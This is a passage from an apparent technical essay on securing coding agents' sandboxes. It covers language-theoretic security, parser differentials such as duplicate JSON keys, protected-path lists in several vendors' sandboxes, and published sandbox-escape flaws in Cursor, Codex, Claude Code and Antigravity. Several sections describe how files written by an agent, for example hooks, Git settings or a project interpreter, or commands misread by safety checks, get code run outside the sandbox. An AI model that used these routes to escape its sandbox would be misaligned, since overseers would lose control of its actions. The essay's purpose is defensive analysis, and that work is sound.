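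Proofs about particular programs have also become easier to produce. In a talk listed in the programme of LangSec (2026), Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg described language models as ubiquitous in generating such proofs. The bottleneck is now writing the specification, which states what the program should do. Vanegue reported preliminary experiments in which models wrote specifications for several million lines of open-source code, and raised the risk of circularity when a specification comes from the code itself. Circularity would make the check useless for a suspicious build script. If the script copies private keys, a specification derived from it would include copying private keys and the proof would succeed, so somebody has to decide independently what the script is for.

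### Weird machines and intended features

Security researchers use the term "weird machine" for computation that a program's designers did not intend but that inputs can drive. Hooks and macros look like good candidates, since both turn a file into a program. Whether they qualify matters in practice, because the way to fix a weird machine is to repair the program that contains it.

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) described attacks as programs that run on weird machines. It also treated a working attack as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people thought impossible. Dullien complained in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) that the LangSec literature used the term "weird machine" vaguely, and he gave it a formal definition.

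Dullien starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, which has a finite set of states and definite rules for moving between them. The actual software imitates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer. Every state of the computer then falls into one of three groups:

- A sane state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state is a step on the way from one sane state to the next, and leads there whatever further input arrives.
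- A weird state is any other state.

A programming error or hardware fault may put a program into a weird state, one that its code was never written to handle. The code keeps running, and each further input moves the program into another weird state. Dullien defines the weird machine as the resulting computing device, with the attacker's inputs as its instructions. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

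Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, and an attacker who sends *n* messages should have a chance of at most *n*/2<sup>32</sup> of obtaining someone else's secret, which is no better than guessing. Dullien wrote the server in two ways and let the attacker change a single bit of memory, once, at any moment. Dullien proved that this gives the attacker no significant advantage when the secrets are stored in a plain array. The attacker can obtain the secret, however, if the server uses linked lists, where each entry records the location of the next. The server accepts any pair of 32-bit numbers as a valid message, so even a perfect recogniser would have let the attack through.

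By this definition, hooks and filters are not weird machines. When Git runs a hook, it moves from one intended state to another, as its manual describes. Dullien also requires a security property to be a true statement about the intended machine. "No project setting starts a program" was never true of Git, so it isn't a security property that running a hook could violate. If a sandbox's designer relied on that statement, the mistake is in the sandbox's design, and Git's code may have no bug.

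The label might still apply if we count the sandbox designer's intentions instead of those of Git's developers. A hook that ran outside the sandbox would then be an unintended state. But this stretches the idea a long way, because a designer who combines two products can read what each one does.

Ali, Locasto and Smith use a wider definition in *Weird Machines in Package Managers*, a 2024 workshop paper. They count any valid input that reaches latent functions of a system. They showed that the descriptive data in packages for RPM, the package manager of Fedora and several other Linux systems, is enough to carry out any computation. But they deliberately left out the scripting languages that RPM intentionally supports, so their study didn't cover install scripts, the nearest thing in RPM to a hook.

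A developer can fix a weird machine by correcting the error that lets inputs reach it, and no honest user will miss it. But people use hooks, and even a perfect recogniser for Git's settings would accept a hook entry, because it is a valid part of that language. The OpenSSL survey counted failures of a program to do what its developers meant. Hooks work as intended, so we can't use the survey to estimate how many hidden interpreters better parsing would make safe.

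A looser remark by Bratus and colleagues fits hidden interpreters better. They say a successful exploit is always evidence that somebody made a wrong assumption about what a system can compute. Their example is a hoax from when email was plain text, which warned that a message called Good Times would harm whoever read it. People who understood computers rightly laughed at it. Within a few years, mail programs began to run active content, and advice not to open unfamiliar messages became sensible.

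### What carries over to project files

The LangSec rule that applies most directly is to use the least expressive language that will do the job. Sassaman and colleagues treat computing power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as access to files. The page builder could offer three formatters, supply all three itself and reject any other value. Somebody could then examine the three programs once, and the settings file would be nearly as easy to check as the one with 24 valid forms. But a short word in a settings file, which has no computing power of its own, can still invoke a powerful program. A designer therefore also has to consider the authority of any program a value can invoke, as well as the complexity of the grammar.

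Sassaman and colleagues also point out that an input can be valid for one component but invalid for the system around it. A database may accept any well-formed query, while the web shop in front of it should send only a few kinds. Similarly, a line can be valid in Git's settings even though an agent should not write it. A sandbox could define a smaller language containing only the settings the agent may change, and check each file against it. This list has to name what is permitted. It would have rejected the hook entries introduced in Git 2.54, which a search for known dangers would have missed.

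This works for settings, which people can list, but badly for general-purpose languages. The developers of the search engine Elasticsearch let users include scripts in their queries and tried to filter out the dangerous ones. The filter failed, and users could run arbitrary code on the server. Momot and colleagues think that restricting such a language to a safe subset is either impractical or impossible.

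Recognition before use is harder to ensure for files than inside a single program, where the programmer can make sure that the recogniser runs first. In the treasurer's project, five programs outside the sandbox read the files at different times, so a check at the end of the session comes too late for any program that has already acted.

A check also covers only the bytes it examined. In a paper in the 2026 LangSec programme, Brady and Smith describe a tool that finds where a program needs to validate its data. If a function passes a value on unchanged, the next function can rely on the earlier check, but a changed value needs a new one. The tool follows values inside a program, but the same reasoning applies to files in a workspace. If the agent can write to a file after the check, the check is no longer reliable.

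LangSec's central promise is that a program that fully recognises its input before processing it can rely on its assumptions about that input. That is most of the security an encryption library or an image viewer needs. It is not enough when the input is a file that names a program to run, because the file can meet every assumption and still cause harm.

### LangSec's work on agents

von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), applied the approach to two features of AI products. One is structured output, where a model has to reply in a fixed format, often JSON, that other software can load directly. The other is tool use, which coding agents depend on. They argue that the parsers for structured output have grown piecemeal and will repeat the old mistakes, and that tool use needs a system that can enforce policies, such as one that stops a database tool from ever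 deleting data.

The argument about structured output is sound, because ordinary recognisers can handle these ordinary formats, but it only partly covers tool use. When an agent asks to write a file, a recogniser can check that the request is well formed and that the path lies inside the workspace. It can't determine from the request what effect the file's content will have, because that depends on which program reads the file later, and the request doesn't contain that information.

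Their evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. They surveyed five founders of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Four of the five used structured outputs or specialised languages, and one had written a parser for them. One hosting company reported that 21.2% of the requests it handled involved structured output and 32.7% involved tool calls. These figures are weak evidence about other companies and don't measure how often anything goes wrong. They describe their table of attacks on tools as theoretical, though they also cite two kinds of attack that other researchers had described. They suggest sandboxing where enforcing a policy is too hard. For a coding agent, this only moves the problem, because the files still leave the sandbox.

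One of the six papers at the 2026 workshop is about agents. In *CBCL*, O'Connor (2026) designed a language in which agents send each other messages and can teach each other new kinds of message. The language starts with eight basic kinds, such as telling and asking. A new kind is a template that expands into the basic ones. Templates can't refer to themselves or redefine the basic kinds, and they must stay within fixed limits on depth and size. O'Connor proved, with 176 theorems checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the language stays deterministic context-free however many new kinds the agents add.

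This work carries out the LangSec programme very thoroughly, and it stops at the same boundary as the formatter. O'Connor rules out weird machines in the parser and in template expansion, but leaves the tools behind the messages and the meaning of agents' actions out of scope. One agent can send another a valid request to build a project, and the proofs don't cover what the build will do. O'Connor's comparison of protocols places today's agent frameworks in the highest class of complexity because their tool calls can run arbitrary code.

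### Sorting the treasurer's files

A practical approach is to check whether a file contains a feature, not whether the feature is harmful. A recogniser can determine whether a spreadsheet contains a macro, because that is a question about syntax. Whether the macro is safe depends on its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. For each of the seven files in the treasurer's eight pairs, there is a useful question about syntax that a recogniser can answer.

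| File | What a recogniser can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Git attributes file | It uses only filter names from a list | What those filters do with the content |
| Git local settings | It contains only permitted settings | What a program named in any other setting would do |
| Package manifest | It has no scripts and names only listed versions of packages | What the code in those packages does |
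| Team's agent settings | They contain no hooks | What a hook would do |
| Editor task file | It defines no tasks, or only listed ones | What the programs that the tasks start will do |
| Project's Python interpreter | It matches a trusted copy byte for byte | What an unfamiliar interpreter would do |
| Spreadsheet | It contains no macros | What a macro would do |

The Python interpreter is easy to check by comparing it with a trusted copy, even though the program is too large for anyone to read. In formal terms, the check only has to recognise a language with exactly one member, which is the easiest kind. The comparison works only if the agent had no reason to change the interpreter. The manifest is harder to check, because the list of permitted packages would need constant updating.

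All these checks depend on knowing every feature through which the program that opens the file can act. Checking a spreadsheet for macros, for example, does not reveal whether it uses any other active feature the office program may have.

The README, which is in none of the eight pairs, would be the hardest file to check. The model accepts any text, and no grammar separates the sentences it will use as information from those it will follow as instructions.

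## Make the check and the program read a file the same way

A recogniser can detect whether the treasurer's package manifest contains install scripts or the team's agent settings contain hooks. The result is useful only if the program that later opens the file finds the same scripts or hooks. The recogniser and that program are usually written by different people, and they may read the same bytes differently.

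A parser is the part of a program that turns the bytes of a file into something the program can use, such as a list of settings and their values. A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same input and interpret it differently.

### How a correct guard can fail

The guard, *G*, is the check, and the consumer, *C*, is the program that acts on the file. For an input *x*, *G*(*x*) is the meaning the guard extracts and *C*(*x*) is the meaning the consumer extracts. *S* is the set of meanings the policy allows. The guard accepts *x* exactly when *G*(*x*) is in *S*.

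There is a differential wherever *G*(*x*) and *C*(*x*) differ. It defeats the guard if two conditions hold:

- *G*(*x*) is in *S*, so the guard accepts the file.
- *C*(*x*) is not in *S*, so the consumer does something the policy forbids.

Neither condition requires a mistake in the guard. The guard may apply the policy perfectly to everything it reads, but even thorough tests of the guard alone don't cover *C*(*x*). The consumer may be free of bugs too. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, describes differentials as the result of an interaction between components that may each look bug-free.

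The guard and the consumer can read a file differently if the guard rejects it or if the difference doesn't matter to the policy. A guard's developer who isn't sure how the consumer reads an unusual file can therefore have the guard reject it.

Ali and Smith began with a narrower definition, in which two parsers accept the same valid input but build different parse trees, which record how the parts of an input nest inside each other. Many of their 18 examples didn't fit. Sometimes the input was invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. In other cases, the programs agreed on the structure but interpreted it differently. For example, at GitLab, a code-hosting service, a front server screened requests before passing them to the main application. Both read the requests correctly, but only the application acted on an optional line that changed the request's type.

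A check on project files runs the same risk whenever the program that reads them gains a feature, such as the hooks that Git now accepts in its settings.

### A JSON file that repeats a key

Suppose the treasurer's page builder now reads its settings from a JSON file. A JSON object is a collection of names, often called keys, each with a value. The club prints its accounts, so a guard allows only the light theme. Somebody edits the file by hand and forgets to delete a line:

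```
{ "theme": "light", "rows": 25, "theme": "dark" }
```

Parsers treat the repeated key in several ways. The last column shows what happens if the two themes change places.

| Parser's rule | Theme in this file | Theme with the two values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First value wins | light | dark |
| Last value wins | dark | light |
| Keep all values | light and dark | dark and light |
| Reject repeated keys | error | error |

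If a file repeats a key, and the guard takes the first value while the page builder takes the last, the guard can accept the file and the page still comes out dark. Exchanging the two rules doesn't help, because a file with the values in the opposite order then causes the same failure. A guard that rejects repeated keys is safe whichever rule the page builder follows, and the treasurer only has to delete a line.

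Often nobody chose the rule. A parser stores each value in a table as it reads the file. In some tables a second value with the same name replaces the first, and in others a search stops at the first match. Ali and Smith trace a serious flaw in Android to this difference. Android apps come as ZIP archives, which can contain two files with the same name. The code that checked an app's signature and the code that installed the app picked different files, so Android could install code that nobody had signed.

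*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, recommends that the names within an object be unique but does not require it. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable", and notes that many parsers report only the last value, while others report an error or return all the values. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel standard from TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript language, does not require unique names either. It also gives no meaning to the order of the name/value pairs, so a parser that keeps only the first or last value for a repeated name relies on an order that has no meaning in JSON.

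It is less clear whether a parser may reject an object with a repeated name. Bray requires parsers to accept every text that fits the grammar, and such an object does fit. But TC39 allows a program to restrict which valid texts it will process. A guard's developer can reasonably rely on TC39's rule, since a guard is meant to refuse some files that other programs would accept.

A security reviewer for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes Bray's standard, raised this problem in March 2017, when the standard was still a draft. The reviewer warned that if parsers use only the first or last of several repeated names, data could bypass security checks in systems that mix parsers. The final version's security section covers the danger of running JSON as JavaScript code but doesn't mention repeated names.

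Some libraries have since become stricter. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), version 1 of the Go programming language's JSON library keeps the last value when a key is repeated, while version 2 rejects repeated keys. This is an improvement, but while programs use both versions, version 1 may accept a file that version 2 rejects.

### Certificates with several names

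The best-known early study of parser differentials is about website certificates. When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a statement that links an encryption key to the site's name. A company called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the site. Here the authority is the guard and the browser is the consumer, and they usually run software from different makers.

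The part of a certificate that names its owner can hold many details, such as a city and an organisation. The authority could verify only the "common name", which held the site's address, and an applicant could include more than one common name. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009; conference version 2010) compared how common software libraries handled this. OpenSSL returned only the first common name, Internet Explorer's library accepted all of them, and Firefox's accepted only the last. An authority could therefore check an address that the applicant owned and sign a certificate that some browsers would accept for somebody else's site. Some libraries also ended a name at a special character that others read as part of the name.

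It was unclear who should fix this. Kaminsky and colleagues described the problem as "smeared" across browser makers, library maintainers and certificate authorities. They listed four flaws in how software read names. They thought library maintainers had to act on all four, and that browser makers and certificate authorities might also have to act on three of them.

Ali and Smith found examples from as early as 2000, though researchers usually credit the certificate study with the idea. Two of that study's researchers brought the idea into LangSec. In 2011, Sassaman and colleagues described a general method of giving two programs the same input, comparing their parse trees and treating every difference as a possible flaw. They also used the idea to explain why security monitors, such as programs that watch network traffic for attacks, disappoint their users. A monitor has to read each message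 just as its target does, so its designers have replaced the problem of checking input with that of proving two parsers equivalent. The designer of a sandbox that parses project files with its own code faces the same problem.

### Differentials in coding agents

Several published flaws in coding agents follow this pattern, although the guard sometimes reads a path or a command instead of a file. Vendors have fixed all the flaws described here. The CVE numbers come from a public list of known flaws.

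Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a sandbox rule that identified Git's data folder by its usual name, but Git can keep that data under another name. Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that Cursor had patched this in version 3.0.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-55607 Claude Code* (June 2026) describes a related flaw in Claude Code. The way Claude Code handled worktrees, which are extra working folders for one Git project, allowed confusion over which folder was Git's, and this could lead to code running outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

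In another case, Claude Code used an unvalidated Git file in the project to decide whether the user had already trusted the folder. A malicious project could use the file to skip the trust prompt and run its hooks immediately. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected and 2.1.84 as fixed, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April. The case is a looser example of a differential. Claude Code checked trust for a folder that the file pointed to, but ran the hooks from the folder the user had opened.

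Codex had a list of commands that it could run without asking the user, and Cohen and colleagues found that it judged some Git commands by name alone, even though the rest of a command can change what it does. Since version 0.95.0, Codex also inspects the options that follow the name, according to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), published on 4 February. OpenAI had already fixed a similar mistake in version 0.9.0. Earlier versions automatically approved a search tool whatever options the command contained, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025).

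Inspecting the whole command helps only if the check reads it correctly. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), a record that OpenAI published on 1 September, describes a differential in the strict sense, in which Codex's safety check interpreted part of a command differently from PowerShell, the Microsoft command language that would run it. Codex could therefore run a file-writing command without asking for approval. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.131.0 of the command-line product. The flaw dated from version 0.72.0, so it remained after the check on Git commands became stricter.

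The same record shows the value of a control that doesn't depend on parsing. The flaw bypassed the request for approval but did not turn off the file sandbox, which by default could still block writes outside the permitted folders on macOS and Linux. The operating system decides whether to allow a write when the program attempts it, so the decision doesn't depend on how the approval check parsed the command.

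The check can also be a person reading the file. Von Hippel and Miyazono cite an attack that hides characters in configuration files for AI tools, so the model reads text that a person can't see. Ali and Smith include a similar case, in which source code appears on screen in a different order from the one the compiler reads. In both cases, even a careful developer reviews different text from what the model or compiler reads.

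### Why nobody can compare all parsers

No algorithm can always tell whether two context-free grammars define the same language, so we can't always prove that the check and the program agree on every file. The usual proof that no such algorithm exists again relies on Turing's result about whether programs finish.

Take any program *P* together with its input. We can write a complete run of *P* as a text that lists the state of the computer after every step and ends when *P* finishes. Now compare two grammars:

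- *A* generates every possible text.
- *B* generates every text except a correct record of a complete run of *P*.

It may seem surprising that *B* can be context-free. But a text that isn't a correct record must contain a mistake somewhere, and a pushdown automaton that may guess can guess where it is. If the mistake is a wrong step, the automaton uses its stack to compare the state before the step with the state after it. (The record has to write every second state backwards, because a stack returns symbols in reverse order.)

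If *P* never finishes, there is no correct record to leave out, so *A* and *B* define the same language. If *P* does finish, their languages differ by exactly one text. An algorithm that could determine whether any two context-free grammars define the same language could therefore determine whether *P* finishes.

Real parsers are even harder to compare. They are written in Turing-complete languages, so Rice's theorem applies to them, and many have no grammar that anyone could extract. Ali and Smith found one that just ran a text-search tool to look for a keyword.

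Ali and Smith also point out a more hopeful result. An algorithm can always tell whether two context-free grammars generate the same texts with parse trees of the same shape. It puts brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, so that the shape of the tree becomes part of the text. The bracketed languages are deterministic, so an algorithm can compare them. Ali and Smith suggest using this to look for differentials, which seems worth trying, but it would miss the repeated key. A first-wins parser and a last-wins parser can build the same tree from the treasurer's file, with three pairs in the same order. They differ only when they turn the tree into a table of settings.

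Testing can find many differentials. Researchers generate large numbers of inputs, feed each one to both programs and compare the results. This is useful before a release, but it can't show that no differentials remain.

### What the remedies cost

These limits apply to arbitrary pairs of parsers. A sandbox designer can choose the guard and sometimes influence the consumer, and so can avoid having to compare two unrelated programs.

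One way to do this is to give the check and the program the same parser. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a tool that protects a database from malicious queries. It takes the database's own grammar and removes every rule that a set of known good queries doesn't need. Dejector then accepts only queries with the same structure as the good ones, and the database accepts all of those too, because the smaller grammar is part of its own. Several rival tools used a separate grammar, and their designers offered no proof that it matched the database's.

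However, Dejector depends on the exact version of the database's parser. A guard for the treasurer's project would need parsers from Git, the package manager, the editor, the office program and the agent's harness, and would have to be updated whenever one of them changed. Even then, sharing a parser only ensures that the guard and the program read a single file the same way. Git combines settings from several files, so a guard that reads one of them with Git's own code may still be unable to determine which value Git will use.

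Another remedy is to pass on the parsed result and discard the original bytes. If a first-wins guard parsed the treasurer's file and wrote a new one from the result, the new file would contain a single light theme, and every parser would read it the same way. This works very well inside one program, because the parser can pass on its table of settings directly. With separate programs, the guard usually has to write a file again, which can reintroduce ambiguity. Ali and Smith describe a 2022 flaw in the video-calling service Zoom, whose server parsed each chat message and wrote a new one for the recipient. The server preserved a malformed character, and the recipient's software could then read one message as two. Kaminsky and colleagues found a similar problem in OpenSSL, which by default printed certificate names without clearly showing where one part ended and the next began.

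Rewriting also annoys developers, because the new file may lose their comments and layout, and the diff fills with unintended changes. The guard must also stop the agent from changing the new file before the consumer reads it.

A canonical form allows only one way to write each meaning. The guard can parse a file, write it out in canonical form and reject the original if the bytes differ. The guard doesn't change the developer's file, but every tool that writes the file has to use the canonical form. Canonical forms are also common for paths, since several paths can lead to the same folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a flaw that could let the model choose the folder where Codex's sandbox allowed writing, even one outside the user's project. Since version 0.39.0, released in September 2025, Codex converts the path that sets this boundary to canonical form and validates it.

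But the check and the program must use the same canonical form. Ali and Smith describe a 2020 flaw in a product from the network company F5, in which two web servers each converted addresses to a canonical form before using them. One server kept a part of the address that the other removed, so the first server let through requests it should have stopped. A canonical path wouldn't have fixed Cursor's rule either, because a folder's name doesn't determine whether Git keeps its data there.

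Rejecting ambiguous files is often the easiest remedy, and for some formats the guard can do this regardless of which parser the consumer uses. According to Bray, all JSON software will match the same values to the same names if the names in an object are unique. Software that uses the common number format will also read whole numbers between −(2<sup>53</sup> − 1) and 2<sup>53</sup> − 1 identically. A guard could require both unique names and numbers in this range, and most settings files would probably pass unchanged.

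Some working files would fail. Bishop Fox, a security company, found developers who deliberately repeat a key so that the ignored value can serve as a comment. Some other formats need repeated keys. Git's settings, for example, allow several values for some entries. The guard's developer also has to know every source of ambiguity, and Bray's assurance about unique names is not quite enough. Trail of Bits notes that Go's first JSON library ignores the difference between capital and lowercase letters when it matches names. It can therefore treat `Theme` and `theme` as one setting, although they are different names in JSON. A careful guard should reject that pair too.

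Finally, the check can query the program to find out how it resolved the file. Git, for example, can report where it keeps a project's data and which value of a setting applies. The check then needs no parser of its own, and the result reflects the installed version of Git and all the files that Git combines. This approach would have suited Cursor's rule well.

But the guard then has to run the consumer on files that it hasn't yet approved, and the consumer may act on them. Codex had a version of this problem. Its safety check for PowerShell commands could run a program supplied by the project before the sandbox applied. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.136.0, according to Aikido. A guard should therefore use a copy of the consumer that the agent can't replace, and run it inside a sandbox. The answer may still be wrong for the developer's terminal, where Git might also read personal settings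 that the sandbox hides.

Rejecting ambiguous files would cause the treasurer little trouble with the package manifest and the team's agent settings, which are both ordinary JSON. The editor's task file needs more care because VS Code allows comments there and standard JSON does not, so the guard has to parse the file as VS Code does. For Git's local settings, the guard would do better to use Git itself to read them. The spreadsheet is the hardest to guard because it is an archive with further files inside, and the guard has to read both the archive and those files the same way the office program does.

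## Limit which files the agent may write

A protected path is a file or folder inside the workspace that the sandbox keeps the agent from changing. A protected file needs no recogniser, and it doesn't matter whether two parsers would read it differently. If the treasurer's sandbox protects Git's own folder, the agent can't change Git's local settings, so nobody has to parse them to check that they're safe. Choosing which paths to protect is hard, because an agent that can't write to most of a project isn't much use.

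### Read-only parts of a writable folder

In *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, Vaughan (2026) describes how Codex protects paths on Linux. Codex adds folders to bubblewrap's view of the disk from broadest to narrowest. It might add the whole project as writable, then add Git's folder again on top as read-only, so the kernel blocks commands that try to write there. A still narrower layer can restore access, so a user can hide a folder of secrets but leave the public keys inside it readable.

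Seatbelt, the macOS framework, has no layers. Whenever a command tries to write, macOS compares the path with the policy.

The two methods differ most for files that don't exist yet. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a package that can confine a whole program, including Claude Code itself. On macOS, according to Anthropic, it also protects folders that appear during a session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of what to protect once, at launch. It reliably covers the top level of the project and does a quick search for similar files deeper down, but it doesn't cover anything created later in the session. Anthropic therefore tells users to review what an unattended session created. *Sandboxing*, from the documentation for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar warning.

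A Linux layer also can't cover a file that doesn't exist. If a protected file is missing, Claude Code's own sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs, then removes it. Anthropic warns that if something kills the session first, these placeholders stay behind and may prevent Claude Code from saving the user's settings.

Another difficulty, Zed points out, is that a path is only a name, so it can refer to one file when the user approves access and to another a moment later. On Linux, Zed avoids this by opening the file first and holding on to the file itself. It can't guarantee the same for projects on a Windows drive, though its developers couldn't escape the sandbox this way in their tests.

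These limits apply only to processes inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when it is on, it confines shell commands but not the built-in tools that Claude uses to edit files. Those tools follow separate permission rules, which have their own protected paths. Anyone evaluating Claude Code has to check both lists of protected paths, or run the whole program inside the runtime or a virtual machine.

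### What vendors protect by default

The table compares the documentation of five sandboxes. The dates matter because vendors keep changing the lists.

| Sandbox | Protected inside the project | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (May 2026) | Git's folder, wherever the project keeps it, and two folders of agent settings | Newer permission profiles let users override the protection of Codex's own folder |
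| Cortex Code (June 2026) | Git hooks | None |
| Zed (August 2026) | All of Git's own data | None for a sandboxed command |
| Claude Code's command sandbox (October 2026) | Git hooks and local settings, Claude Code's settings and hooks, editor folders, shell startup files | None, unless the user turns off all file limits |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime (November 2026) | Git hooks and local settings, some of Claude Code's configuration, shell startup files | Users can make Git's local settings writable |

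Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes an experimental sandbox for the data company's coding agent. Its list of protected files mostly covers files outside the project, such as the user's shell startup files and the settings that control remote logins. Anthropic's runtime has a shorter list than the sandbox built into Claude Code, which Anthropic also makes. Anthropic tells people who run Claude Code inside the runtime to protect the rest of its configuration themselves, because a session could otherwise leave behind hooks that run unconfined the next time.

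The Codex row comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex's list of protected folders at first contained only Git's folder, and only on macOS. OpenAI knew that Codex would soon start reading settings from inside projects, so it added the folder that would hold them, again on macOS first. Cursor did not properly protect Git's settings and hooks until version 2.5. Intruder, a security company, lists the earlier gap as CVE-2026-26268, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10.

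The products also resolve conflicting rules differently. Suppose a user forbids writing to a documents folder but allows it in one folder inside it. Cortex Code applies the prohibition to both folders. Codex's permission profiles, according to OpenAI, apply the narrower rule, so the agent can write to the inner folder. Codex's approach is more convenient, but it makes a policy harder to audit, since one rule can allow writing to part of a folder that another rule protects.

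### Forbidden paths or permitted paths

All five sandboxes use a permitted list outside the workspace, so the agent can write there only where a rule allows it. Inside the workspace they use a forbidden list, so the agent can write anywhere except the protected paths. The agent can therefore write to any workspace file that nobody thought to protect, whereas a permitted list would make that file read-only.

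We can try both on the treasurer's project, where eight pairs of a file and a program need a control. A forbidden list much like Claude Code's would contain Git's folder, the agent's settings and the editor's folder, which would remove three pairs. The other five involve the Git attributes file, the package manifest (which two programs read, so it counts twice), the project's Python interpreter and the spreadsheet.

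If the permitted list contains only the source code folder, the README and the manifest, three pairs remain. Two are the manifest's. The third remains because Git also reads attributes files in subfolders, and the agent could create one in the source folder.

Now the treasurer installs two new tools and runs both outside the sandbox, but nobody updates either list. The first tool, a preview program, reads a settings file at the top level of the project and starts whatever program the file names. The second, a page builder, runs small scripts from the source folder.

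| | Pairs left by the forbidden list | Pairs left by the permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | 5 | 3 |
| After installing the preview program | 6 | 3 |
| After also installing the page builder | 7 | 4 |

The permitted list covers the preview program even though the list's author had never heard of that program. It doesn't help with the page builder, because the agent already has permission to write where the scripts are. A tighter list might use patterns to allow only certain types of file in the source folder, but OpenAI notes that such patterns are less portable for write rules on Linux and Windows, and recommends exact paths or whole folders.

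A user also finds out at once when a path is missing from a permitted list, because the agent's work stops, whereas everything appears to work when a path is missing from a forbidden list. This is a good reason to prefer permitted lists, but users tend to add paths to them to get the agent working again. For example, the treasurer's agent can add a package to the manifest but can't install it for testing, because the packages go in a folder that isn't on the list. The treasurer will probably add that folder. The agent can then change any of the installed code, which the treasurer may later run outside the sandbox.

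### What the limits cost

Committing a change in Git requires writing to Git's folder. When OpenAI made that folder read-only, it noted that commits would fail by default and that Codex would have to ask for permission. Claude Code's sandbox protects only the hooks and local settings, so an agent can commit without asking. The narrower protection is more convenient, but its designers have to know which parts of Git's folder can make Git run code.

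In Claude Code's sandbox, merging or switching branches fails if Git needs to replace a protected file, which can easily happen when a team keeps its agent settings in the project. Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox.

Approvals of this kind can allow more than the user intends. In Zed, users cannot approve writes to Git's data for a sandboxed command, so an agent that has to commit must ask to run without a sandbox, which also lifts the limits on other files and on the network. Any Git hooks and filters that the commit triggers then run outside the sandbox too. In Claude Code, a standing rule that allows a command also lets Claude retry it outside the sandbox without asking. Users can also permanently exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an exempt command acts on a file in the project, Claude can write the file and then run the command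 on it with the user's full access.

Protecting the manifest would hinder agents even more. Sharma and colleagues found that agents routinely add dependencies, and they would have to stop and ask each time.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published seven findings about four products: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen and colleagues sorted them into four failure modes:

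- Forbidden lists that can't keep up with everything an operating system offers.
- Project configuration that is really executable code.
- Lists of safe commands that go by a command's name and ignore the rest of it.
- Privileged services that run on the same machine but outside the sandbox.

| What the finding involved | Product | Failure mode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook settings in the project | Cursor | Project configuration | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
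| The project's Python interpreter | Cursor | Project configuration | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git data under another name | Cursor | Project configuration | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Editor task file | Antigravity | Project configuration | Google lowered the severity |
| Git commands approved by name | Codex | Safe commands | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Local container service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Privileged services | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 |
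| macOS sandbox policy | Antigravity | Forbidden lists | Google lowered the severity |

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. This pattern covers more than project files. Four of the seven findings depend on a project file that something outside the sandbox reads and acts on, and protected paths could have stopped those four. Protected paths would have done little about the other three, which involve a command, a service and operating system features.

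The hook finding shows how a list of forbidden files goes out of date. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, Cursor could run hooks from a project's Claude settings file without asking the user to approve them specifically. A Cursor developer who protected only Cursor's own settings would have missed that file because it belongs to Anthropic's product. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the advisory to 15 June and rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

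Advisories for two more of the Cursor findings appeared on 11 August, after Pillar's series. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) covers the Python interpreter, and its *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) covers the container service. Both advisories concern Cursor on macOS, and both flaws are rated 7.7.

Vendors disagreed with the researchers, and with each other, about what counts as a flaw. OpenAI paid a bounty for the command finding and treated it as high severity. Cursor agreed that the container finding was a high-severity flaw. Codex had the same exposure, but Pillar Security's *One Docker socket to rule them all* sums up the response for Codex as "not intended, but not a bug either". Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported the container finding as resolved in general, but the advisory Pillar links to is Cursor's.

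Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid and praised their quality, but lowered their severity. It considered the attacks difficult because they need social engineering or a user who trusts a project containing a prompt injection. As of July, Google had not patched either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar replied that developers take this risk every day. Neither side offered figures on how often developers trust a malicious project, so the likelihood of the attacks is unclear. Even so, Pillar has the better argument about the sandbox itself. People use a sandbox in case injected text takes control of the model, so the need for an injection is weak evidence of whether the sandbox works.

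Pillar sells a product that records what an agent wrote, which program read it and whether anything ran as a result, so it benefits if customers think sandboxes are not enough. In November 2026, Pillar announced that Vanta would acquire it. Even so, the fixes and advisories support Pillar's individual findings, but not its prediction that "thousands more" will follow. The general pattern was already known, since Techzine notes that another security company, Cymulate, had described a similar method earlier in the year.

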